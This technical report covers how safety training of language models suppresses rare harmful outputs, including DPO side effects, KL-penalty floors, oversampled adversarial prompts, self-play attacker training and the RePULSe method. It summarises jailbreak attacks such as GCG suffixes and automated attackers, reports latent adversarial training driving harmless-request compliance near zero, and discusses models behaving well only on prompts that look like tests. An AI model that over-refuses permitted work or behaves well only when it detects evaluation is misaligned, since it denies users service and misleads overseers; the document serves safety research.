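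*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports such a failure. DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The researchers attribute this to pairs of answers with similar internal representations. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Removing the most similar pairs largely prevented the drop in refusals.

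Ren and Sutherland found the same displacement in their own DPO runs. They summed the log-probabilities of the most probable token at each position. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), this total rose from −113 to −63, while almost every other text they tracked became less probable. The most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the paper suggests that this displacement could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

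DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, many of which the model would rarely write. Reinforcement learning penalizes the policy's own samples, which tend to be more probable, so squeezing should generally be milder. The exception is when a rare catastrophic output is sampled, because the penalty then falls on a very unlikely token. Peng and colleagues derive the same result for GRPO without clipping. When the penalized token isn't the most likely one, the most likely token gains the most probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also links squeezing to rejected answers that are "easy negatives", in models that handle both images and text.

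Ren and Sutherland reduced squeezing by first fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that DPO later penalized text the model was more likely to produce. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons with the standard method's when ChatGPT judged them, and 60% when Claude did. For a catastrophic output, this remedy would mean first teaching the model to produce it. Using a smaller update step is a less risky way to limit the side effects, but it also weakens the suppression each time the output is sampled.

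### The floor set by a KL penalty

Many training runs include a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective is then

```
average reward  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty applies over the whole run, unlike the limits on a single update. The policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

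```
π*(y | x)  =  π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Here r(y) is the reward of completion y, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If acceptable answers all earn Δ more than harmful ones, and harmful ones are rare in the reference model, the harmful set's probability at the optimum is approximately

```
p_floor  ≈  p_ref · exp( −Δ / β )
```

where p_ref is the set's probability under the reference model. A thousandfold reduction is possible only if Δ is more than 6.9 times β.

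Zhao and colleagues' larger experiment is a realistic example. It used a β of 2 in this notation, rewards usually ranged from about −10 to 10, and an output counted as bad below −7. If acceptable answers score 5 and a harmful one scores −7, then Δ = 12 and the penalty limits the reduction in probability to a factor of e⁶, or about 400. An output that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁶ can't go below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ at the optimum, so a target of 10⁻⁹ is out of reach even with unlimited sampling. In their smaller experiment, β was 0.2, so a reward gap of 10 allows a reduction by a factor of e⁵⁰, and the limit doesn't matter in practice (own arithmetic).

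The floor depends on how the reward model scores the harmful answer. If it scores a harmful answer the same as an acceptable one, Δ is zero and the optimum leaves p at its reference value. If it scores the harmful answer higher, the optimum raises p.

A KL penalty also limits how much an answer is suppressed indirectly when other answers gain probability. At the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. An answer can rise from a probability of 0.9 to 0.999 and stay there only if its reward exceeds that of the other answers by about 4.7 times β (own arithmetic).

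Su and colleagues object to the penalty because even the optimal policy can still give every harmful answer that the reference model can give. A softmax model never gives any answer zero probability anyway, so the size of the minimum probability matters more than its existence. For harmful prompts, their method lowers this minimum by comparing the policy with a reference model that has received an added instruction to follow ethical standards. If the instruction makes the reference model ten times less likely to give a harmful answer, the minimum also falls tenfold. With the DPO version of their method, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 28% to 21% on AdvBench and from 42% to 37% on HarmBench. A separate helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

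The floor is the level training would eventually reach, but it doesn't determine how quickly training gets there. A run that never samples the harmful output may stop far above the floor.

### Effect on the waiting time

The waiting-time calculation included an example in which side effects changed p by one part in a million per update. The table extends that example to other sizes of change, again with batches of 512 and F = 1.25 (own arithmetic).

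| Indirect change in p per update | If it lowers p: updates for a thousandfold reduction without sightings | If it raises p: level at which the decline stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 690,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.9 million | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10 million | 69 million | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A favourable change of one in 10,000 per update would reach the target about a hundred times faster than direct suppression, which takes 7.8 million updates, so the waiting time is not a lower bound on the training that a real network needs. The minimum of 1/p₀ completions isn't a lower bound either, because indirect effects can lower p before the output is ever sampled. An unfavourable change of the same size can stop p from ever reaching the target, so the waiting time is not an upper bound.

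Indirect effects would have to be much larger to matter in a run of ordinary length. To reduce p a thousandfold over InstructGPT's 500 updates, they would have to lower it by about 1.4% in every update (own arithmetic). This is conceivable early in safety training, when batches contain many related faults, but hard to sustain once those faults also become rare.

The size and direction of the indirect change depend on how similar the harmful output is to the texts in each batch, which answers gain probability, and how the reward model scores them. Both can change during the run. The waiting-time formula contains only p₀, q and F, which don't determine either the size or the direction.

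A developer can partly measure the suppression of unsampled outputs by computing their probabilities directly, which takes only one pass through the model for each text. Ren and Sutherland used this method to track answers that were never used in training. A developer could use it to check whether training suppresses a few hundred known harmful completions, but it would miss any that nobody had written down.

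## Oversampling adversarial prompts

The probability p is an average over prompts, so it can hide large differences between them. Harm is *concentrated* if a few rare prompts cause most of it, for example if one prompt in a million leads to a harmful answer half the time and all others are safe. Harm is *diffuse* if every prompt has about the same tiny chance of a harmful answer, such as five in ten million. Both examples have p = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so ordinary training would take equally long to sample a harmful answer in either case.

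But developers choose their training prompts, and they can use a dangerous prompt far more often than users do. If prompt i makes up a share s_i of the training prompts and leads to harm with probability h_i, the chance that a training completion is harmful is

```
Σ_i  s_i · h_i
```

This is a weighted average of the harm rates, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the harm is concentrated in one prompt, training on that prompt alone would raise the chance of a sighting from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.5. If the harm is diffuse, the chance stays at 5 × 10⁻⁷ whatever the shares (own arithmetic).

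When harm is diffuse, training therefore needs new prompts that raise the harm rate. These are *adversarial prompts*, which a person or a program writes to make the model fail. Training on them helps with ordinary prompts only if the suppression transfers. Suppose ordinary prompts lead to harm with probability 10⁻⁶, an attack raises this to 10⁻³, and training uses only the attack. With perfect transfer, a thousandfold reduction on ordinary prompts takes about 4 million completions, instead of the 4 billion needed without the attack. If the log-probability of harm falls only three quarters as much on ordinary prompts as under attack, it takes 40 million. If it falls half as much, the rate under attack has to drop to 10⁻⁹, which takes 4 billion completions, the same as without the attack (own arithmetic, with F = 1.25).

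### The gain from a larger training share

For concentrated harm, the gain has a simple formula. Suppose that a class of similar prompts has a share μ in deployment and a share s in training, and that the model gives harmful answers to this class at rate h and to no other prompts. Then p = μh, but each training completion is harmful with probability sh. To bring p down to q, training has to lower h to q/μ. Putting these values into the waiting-time formula gives

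```
M = (μ / s) · (1/q − 1/p₀) / (F − 1)
```

Oversampling reduces the number of completions needed by a factor of s/μ, which is 10,000 when μ = 10⁻⁶ and s = 1%. With a starting harm rate of 0.5 on the class and an overall target of 10⁻⁹, training needs about 400,000 completions, or 780 batches of 512, instead of 4 billion. That is about one and a half times the length of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run (own arithmetic).

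The table follows the same run in stages and counts updates batch by batch (own arithmetic).

| Harm rate on the class | Overall p | Chance of a sighting per batch at the start | Expected updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ | 92% | 11 |
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 40% | 76 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 5% | 710 |

The total is slightly above 780 because the early batches contain 2.6 harmful completions on average, and an update that stops at the clipping floor has the same effect whether the batch contains one or several. Clipping is the main limit at this stage. Even if every batch contained a harmful completion, the first row would still take 7 or 8 updates, but a suppression factor of 10 would cut that to about one. In the last row, most batches contain no harmful completions, so waiting for one again takes up nearly all of the time.

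The formula also overstates the gain when s is large. If the whole batch came from the dangerous class, the formula would give 4,000 completions, or 8 batches. But the reduction takes 28 separate clipped updates, so it would actually need about 32 batches, and the model would train on nothing else during them (own arithmetic).

To avoid the long final stage, the developer has to keep searching for prompts that still produce harm. When the harm rate on the class has fallen to 0.01, the remaining harm may come from a fiftieth of its prompts, on which the model still fails half the time. If the developer finds those prompts and gives them the whole 1% share, 92% of batches again contain a harmful output. The last tenfold reduction then takes about 20 updates instead of 710 (own arithmetic). If the remaining harm is spread throughout the class, there is no such subset to find.

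These figures exclude the work of finding the prompts. About 4,000 of the 400,000 completions are for the dangerous class, and collecting that many different prompts from ordinary traffic would require screening 4 billion. Screening a prompt with a small classifier takes much less compute than generating and grading an answer, and a developer can reuse or reword prompts. Even so, a developer can get the factor of s/μ only if they can recognise or write prompts of the dangerous class.

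### Importance weights and the objective

Training on a different mix of prompts changes what the average gradient measures. A standard correction is the *importance weight*, which multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the distribution that produced it. Here, the distribution of training prompts is the *proposal*, and each prompt from the dangerous class has the weight

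```
w = μ / s = 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴
```

The class appears 10,000 times as often and each appearance is weighted by a ten-thousandth, so the expected gradient is unchanged, but the gradient estimate is less noisy. In batches of 512, the harmful part of the gradient has a standard deviation about 60 times its mean because the number of harmful completions varies between batches. Weighted oversampling reduces this to about 0.6 times the mean (own arithmetic).

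Reducing the noise does not speed up suppression. If an unweighted sighting divides the harm rate by 1.25, a weighted one divides it by only about 1.00002, assuming that the step size is proportional to the weight. Reaching the target then takes about 280,000 sightings and 4.5 billion completions, no fewer than without oversampling (own arithmetic). The weight also leaves the clipping floor unchanged, because the floor depends on the probability ratio and the sign of the advantage, not the advantage's size. Adam's rescaling of gradients may undo part of the weighting.

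Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, used the weighted version for robots and vehicles that learn in a simulator. A rare event there might be a gust of wind that crashes a helicopter, and the experimenter can simulate such gusts as often as they like. Their method alternates between improving the policy with an importance-weighted gradient and adjusting the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of that gradient. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum of the original objective under certain conditions, including that the proposal gives every possible event some probability, though a poor proposal slows convergence.

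In one test of OFFER, a car has to drive up a hill, and in 1% of episodes the landscape shifts and all penalties are a thousand times as large. OFFER learned substantially better policies than an ordinary policy gradient. If the penalties were otherwise similar, the rare episodes would account for about ten times as much of the expected penalty as all the others (own arithmetic), so even the unchanged objective gives a strong reason to handle them well. By contrast, a harmful completion with p = 10⁻⁶ and a reward of −1 contributes almost nothing to a language model's average reward.

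Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also aimed for good average performance under the original distribution. At each step, their method looks for the distribution of simulator settings that improves the policy most, instead of the one with the least noise.

Leaving out the weights makes suppression faster, but it also changes the objective. Unweighted training on the new mix is equivalent to keeping the original prompt mix and multiplying all rewards on the dangerous class by 10,000 (own derivation). This may be closer to what the developer wants for a catastrophic output, because a score of −1 greatly understates how bad a catastrophe is. But if the scoring rule gives refusals slightly higher scores than useful answers on harmless prompts that resemble the class, that difference is also multiplied by 10,000.

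Measurement still requires the weights. In this example, a harmful share of 10⁻⁵ among the training completions corresponds to p = 10⁻⁹ in deployment, and one needs the weights to convert the first figure to the second. The weights also link adversarial training to estimation. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding bad inputs can estimate the probability of failure if one can compute the weights.

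### How much of the risk comes from the worst prompts

Oversampling helps most if real harm is concentrated in a few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this for Anthropic's Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a given behaviour (h_i in the notation above). For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, because this takes a single pass through the model.

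They then looked at the upper end of the distribution. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they found approximately

```
−log Q(n)  =  C · n^(−γ)
```

where C and γ are positive constants. With each tenfold increase in n, the negative logarithm of Q shrinks by the same factor. To make a forecast, they fit the two constants to the ten highest values in a small test set and extrapolate.

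A numerical example shows how concentrated such a distribution can be. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 produces harm with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula repeats that reduction at each further tenfold step. It therefore predicts a probability of about 0.002 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000. The average over all 100,000 prompts is then about 10⁻⁶, with about half of the harm coming from the worst ten prompts and about 90% from the worst hundred. Training on those hundred alone would produce harmful outputs roughly 900 times as often as random sampling from the whole set (own arithmetic).

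Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts remained accurate when the researchers sampled actual answers to a smaller set of prompts and checked for a telltale keyword.

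These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test prompts always came from the same distribution as the later ones, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The prompts were also attempts to get dangerous information, so the results don't show that harm is equally concentrated in ordinary conversation. Even within this set, Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability, because many small probabilities add up.

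The forecasts can also guide the search. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would turn up a worse prompt for the same budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

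### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, a program that searches for bad prompts has few examples to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore used failures from weaker versions of the same agent. They trained a simulated car and humanoid robot, and recorded which starting conditions led to failure during training, when failures were still common. A second network learned to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The search then drew many conditions at random and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

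For the humanoid, random testing typically needed about 110,000 episodes to find one fall, while the guided search needed 33. For the car, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes and the guided search needed 5. The median improvement across five agents was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car. The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and a random test of the same length would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

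This method works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but for one humanoid it found none, although the agent still fell in other situations. Testing a language model on old jailbreaks, prompts that once got past a model's safeguards, could likewise find no failures even though other prompts still cause them.

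In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the nonprofit Redwood Research used a classifier's failures to train it further. A language model continued short stories, and the classifier had to reject every continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers left the story model unchanged. Contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then produced more with a tool that suggested word substitutions. In the final version, adversarial examples made up about 11% of the training data (own calculation).

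The average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. If search time is inversely proportional to the frequency of failures, failures became about half as frequent after three rounds of attacks and almost 19,000 adversarial examples (own arithmetic). On about 100,000 ordinary test passages, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. Adversarial training did not make the classifier worse on these passages, but the test was far too small to show whether the classifier had improved.

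### Training an attacker alongside the model

Human attackers are too slow to keep up with a model that changes with every update. Later methods use reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker and the model it attacks can then improve together, which is one way to keep searching for new attacks as old ones stop working.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the request and the answer are each harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Training uses PPO's clipped objective for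 both roles and normalizes advantages separately for each.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four fixed test sets. The middle column is for a version trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attack prompts. Both trained versions also had ordinary conversations in their training.

| Test set | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
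| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Self-play roughly halved the success rate on each test and did better than training on fixed attacks on three of the four. A thousandfold reduction would need ten such halvings. Self-play had a larger effect on direct requests, reducing their success rate from 5.6% to 1.0% on HarmBench. These figures do not estimate p in deployment, because the test sets consist of attacks and harmful requests.

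The training curves are consistent with harmful answers becoming rare again during training. The version trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to them, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting because it did worse on other tests. Once the fixed prompts stop producing harmful answers, training on them has nothing left to correct, even if the model remains vulnerable to other prompts. A changing attacker can find prompts that still work, so training continues to sample harmful answers.

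The attacker may also stop learning if the defender becomes too strong, because a GRPO group in which every attack fails provides no gradient. This is the same rare-sampling problem, except that the rare event is now a successful attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains both sides with GRPO, first trains the attacker on a curriculum so that the defender does not dominate.

Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, the defender's response to any prompt has a reward of at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns exactly zero. Because the defender could always refuse, its expected reward at equilibrium can't be lower than that for any prompt. They acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

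The argument also leaves a gap for rare outputs, because it limits only the average reward. Rewards range from −1 to 1, so a defender that earns 0.5 on almost every answer and −1 on one in a million still has an expected reward of about 0.5. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the defender produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ on every prompt (own derivation).

### Prompts that the search misses

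Oversampling directly suppresses only the harm that the search finds. If the search covers 90% of the harm, suppressing that part perfectly reduces p only tenfold, unless the suppression transfers to the rest (own arithmetic). Jones and colleagues warn that optimized attacks can miss behaviours if they search over the wrong kind of input, and can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

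It is hard to confirm that the oversampled prompts cover every dangerous class. In the earlier example, 3,000 clean completions on the dangerous class would show with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 0.001. Showing that no other class contributes as much harm would take about 3 billion completions on ordinary prompts (own arithmetic). Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel with the guided search, which at most doubles the testing required. This protects against a poor search only when failures are common enough for random tests to find, which they are not at a rate of 10⁻⁹.

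Self-play can make an attacker's prompts more varied, but the variety is still limited. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, even when they began from very different requests. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. By the paper's measure, the attacks were as varied as if they had used 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. The classification it used has 35 tactics.

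Training against one search method may also give little protection against another. Wu and Hilton, citing earlier research, call such transfer generally weak. The two adversarial training experiments give more mixed evidence. Ziegler and colleagues found that training on handwritten attacks made new ones slower to find with the word-substitution tool as well. But the researchers found more blatant failures in the final classifier than the contractors had, because they attacked it with different strategies.

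Liu and colleagues tested three attack programs that were not used in training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 22% to 11% for PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and from 17% to 10.5% for AutoDAN, which optimizes a prompt. The rate for X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%, perhaps because the training game had a single turn. The training did transfer to these attacks, but much too weakly to support a claim about one-in-a-billion failures.

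### Refusing too much

The easiest way for a model to avoid giving harmful answers under repeated attack is to refuse every request. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with a form of latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of changing its prompts. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers, but compliance with harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

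Self-play avoided this on the same test, where compliance rose slightly for both models. Half of the starting requests were harmless, and the attacker could win by making one look dangerous enough that the defender refused it. This amounts to oversampling the harmless prompts that the model is most likely to mistake for attacks. Compliance still fell on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, from 98.4% to 93.6% for the Llama model, and to 52.8% in a version that didn't let the model reason privately before answering.

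Other abilities can also decline. Self-play without ordinary conversations in the training data reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on the AlpacaEval quality test from 37% to 21%. Adding such conversations brought it back to 38%. The version without private reasoning stayed near 38% even without those conversations, so the safety reward alone doesn't explain the drop. But oversampling changes the training objective, and including ordinary data is a practical way to keep the old objective as part of training.

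### Prompts that look like tests

A model might also learn to recognise adversarial prompts and behave well only on those. Updates on oversampled prompts would then have no effect on how it responds to the same request in real use, however far the measured harm rate fell. Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme version, deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. They treat it as a theoretical possibility and don't test for it.

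The problem can arise even if the model isn't deceptive. If the attacks share a recognisable style, a model can earn a good reward by refusing anything in that style. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the self-play attacks had a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) of 24.7 under the original model, compared with 8.6 for those of the attacker trained alone. They present the higher perplexity as a sign that the attacks were novel. It could also mean that the attacks were easier to tell apart from ordinary requests, although the defender's improvement on other attack programs suggests that it had learned more than one style.

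One way to remove such clues is to select prompts instead of writing them. Uesato and colleagues' search chose only among starting conditions that the environment could have produced. A developer could similarly screen real user prompts for those with the highest predicted risk and oversample them unchanged. No single prompt would then show that it came from a test, although the training set as a whole would be unusual. This method misses dangerous requests that no user has made yet, and those made in situations that the developer cannot record.

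Wu and Hilton instead propose a test distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment, and a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not meet it by accident. The distribution would include the inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves, but each would be so unlikely that random sampling would almost never find it.

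## Drawing or estimating the harmful output directly

Adversarial prompts make harmful answers more common by changing the input. A developer can instead keep the prompt and change how answers are sampled during training, so that a completion with probability 10⁻⁶ under the policy appears in most batches. Zhao and colleagues developed one such method, RePULSe.

### How RePULSe works

RePULSe trains two language models side by side. One is the policy. The other is a proposal, which can start as a copy of the policy and learns to write the low-reward answers that the policy has become unlikely to give. The proposal tries to match a target distribution σ:

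```
σ(y | x)  =  π(y | x) · exp( −κ · r(y) ) / Z(x)
```

Here r(y) is the reward of completion y, κ sets how strongly the target is weighted toward low rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose acceptable answers get a reward of 5 and a harmful answer with p = 10⁻⁶ gets −5. The harmful answer's share of σ is then about 2% with κ = 1 and 99.8% with κ = 2 (own arithmetic). Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with κ between 5 and 30, and with smaller values for a reward model with a wider range of scores.

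The factor π(y | x) keeps the target focused on bad answers that the policy might give, and it also makes the target change as the policy learns. In limited tests, a target based on the original model did worse.

The training program can't sample from σ exactly, so it draws several completions per prompt from the proposal. It gives each an importance weight proportional to its probability under σ divided by its probability under the proposal, with the weights scaled to sum to one. It then trains the proposal on these weighted completions with a loss that penalizes it for missing parts of σ, because a proposal that kept repeating one kind of bad answer would leave the others untouched.

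The policy then moves in the direction

```
g  =  average over π of  A · ∇ log π(y | x)
      −  λ · average over σ of  ∇ log π(y | x)
```

The upper line is the ordinary policy gradient, and the lower line reduces the log-probability of the bad answers. The best values of λ were usually 0.1 to 0.2. Higher values reduced average reward too much, and lower ones did little to reduce bad outputs.

The lower line penalizes every answer from σ equally, whatever its reward. Zhao and colleagues had first tried a policy gradient there too, with the average reward of the bad answers as the baseline. This rewarded bad answers that scored above that average, and the policy quickly learned to give them.

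### Tests on small models

In the toy test with DistilGPT2 described earlier, PPO and REINFORCE (a plain policy gradient method) lowered the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe, that probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was almost the same.

Clipping can't explain why PPO levelled off, because Zhao and colleagues ran it with one pass over each batch, which makes it equivalent to an unclipped method. REINFORCE, which has no clip, slowed too. The test doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from rare sampling and how much from the small weight of a rare output in the average gradient, because RePULSe changes both.

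Without a KL penalty, the toy policy also lost its fluency and ended up writing phrases such as "member member", which the toxicity classifier happened to score well. A weak or moderate KL penalty gave essentially the same results. With a very strong one, RePULSe still had a lower probability of bad outputs than REINFORCE with a modified reward, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

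The larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe needs completions from both models, so the researchers gave every method the same total number of completions, which meant RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the standard methods. The table gives the settings, with totals calculated for this report from the batch sizes and the number of passes over the prompts.

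| | Smaller test | Larger test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum length of an answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Definition of a bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Training completions | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Policy updates, standard methods | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Policy updates, RePULSe | 800 | 2,000 |
| Test completions per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

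Zhao and colleagues trained each method with several settings and compared the best combinations of average return and bad-output rate that each achieved. RePULSe achieved better combinations in both tests, although in the smaller one its advantage appeared only at low rates of bad outputs. The comparison included a version that drew its bad answers from the policy instead of a learned proposal. RePULSe's advantage was larger when all methods made the same number of policy updates.

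RePULSe was also tested against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for tokens to add to a prompt to make the model comply. For each of ten harmful prompts, GCG optimized a ten-token suffix over 250 steps, and the model then gave 1,000 answers. The attack counted as successful if any answer was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but ten prompts are too few for a precise comparison. The test is strict, since a model that gives bad answers only 0.1% of the time under attack would fail it 63% of the time (own arithmetic).

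None of these tests involved outputs as rare as one in a million. In another comparison, the researchers averaged the reward of the worst 0.01% of answers in the smaller test and the worst 0.3% in the larger one. They chose these percentages to give rewards similar to those of bad outputs, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at roughly those rates.

RePULSe's advantage probably also depends on training until the policy has almost finished learning. With weaker KL penalties, the policy learned more slowly. RePULSe could still beat standard methods after two passes over the prompts, but it was far behind standard methods that made four passes with the same number of completions. Zhao and colleagues leave larger models and longer outputs to future work. They also warn that the proposal is a model trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do serious damage if stolen or leaked.

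### A penalty that grows as the output becomes rarer

RePULSe can avoid the slowdown because its penalty on a harmful output increases as the output becomes rarer. Zhao and colleagues show this by rewriting the average over σ as an average over the policy. The method then looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward:

```
modified reward  =  r(y)  −  λ · φ(y) / Z(x)
```

In the main experiments, φ(y) is exp(−κ · r(y)). A simpler target contains only harmful completions, with φ equal to 1 for a harmful completion and 0 for any other. For a single prompt, Z is the total probability of all harmful completions, p, and the penalty is λ/p. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 100 at p = 10⁻³ and 100,000 at p = 10⁻⁶ (own arithmetic).

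This exactly offsets the output's shrinking share of the average. In the earlier two-output softmax, p fell at a rate of 2ηΔp² when p was small, where η is the learning rate and Δ the difference in reward. Replacing Δ with λ/p gives

```
dp/dt  =  −2ηλ · p
```

Every tenfold reduction in p now takes the same number of updates. With η = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ takes about 86 updates, compared with 1.25 billion for the ordinary gradient with Δ = 1 (own arithmetic). This assumes the proposal samples perfectly from σ.

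With this target, the added term is the gradient of −λ · log p. That quantity grows without limit as p approaches zero, while the KL penalty for removing a rare output stays finite. RePULSe can therefore push p below the floor that a KL penalty normally sets. In the earlier example with a floor of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, removing the rest of the harmful probability would in principle reduce the average return by only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ (own derivation). The larger losses in average return when λ was high must therefore have come mainly from changes to other answers.

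Under the exponential target used in the experiments, harmful answers that score Δ lower than acceptable ones dominate σ only while p is well above exp(−κΔ). Below that value, σ consists mostly of acceptable answers, and the slowdown returns. With Δ = 10, the crossover is at p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for κ = 1 and 2 × 10⁻²² for κ = 5 (own arithmetic), so a large κ is important when harmful outputs are very rare.

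A growing penalty does not help if training still samples from the policy. The average penalty is the same, but it comes in one huge update after a very long wait. Rescaling the weights within a small sample also prevents the penalty from reaching its full size. If none of a prompt's five completions is harmful, the weights still sum to one, and most of the penalty falls on the worst of the five (own derivation).

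### Finding the first harmful samples

A proposal that starts as a copy of the policy is at first just as unlikely to produce a harmful completion, so it has to be trained to produce them more often. The exponential target helps because it gives more weight to the worst of the sampled answers, even if none is harmful. The proposal can then move gradually from mediocre answers to bad ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is why the exponential target worked better than one containing only outputs below a reward threshold, which gives no signal until the proposal samples such an output.

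The step-by-step search fails if the rewards don't guide it towards the harmful output. If every answer without a certain dangerous command earns the same reward, the proposal has nothing to learn from until it draws the command by chance, which takes a million completions on average at p = 10⁻⁶. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal may have little to learn from if the model produces few bad outputs at the start.

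*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train a proposal without any examples. The developer supplies a surrogate, a separate score that the program can compute from the model's token probabilities on any text. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and then delete important files, the surrogate could be the probability of the delete command. The command is necessary for the harm but doesn't always cause it. The method trains a copy of the model to raise the surrogate, with a KL penalty that keeps the copy close to the original.

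The researchers use the altered model to measure probabilities. For events where a particular token appears in the output, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within about a factor of 16 of the true value, on average across events. These tests used good surrogates and models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. If a surrogate ignores one route to the harm, the estimate can be much too low without any sign of a problem in the samples.

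The same altered model could supply the harmful completions that RePULSe needs at the start. A developer would have to keep updating the altered model as the policy changed, and suppression would miss any route to harmful output that the altered model did not sample.

A proposal can also be unnecessary if the harmful output is rare because it requires several moderately unlikely steps. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals while it writes many answers in parallel. They group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, using signals from inside the model. They then copy promising answers, drop some of the others and adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The probability estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but poor groups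 make it noisier.

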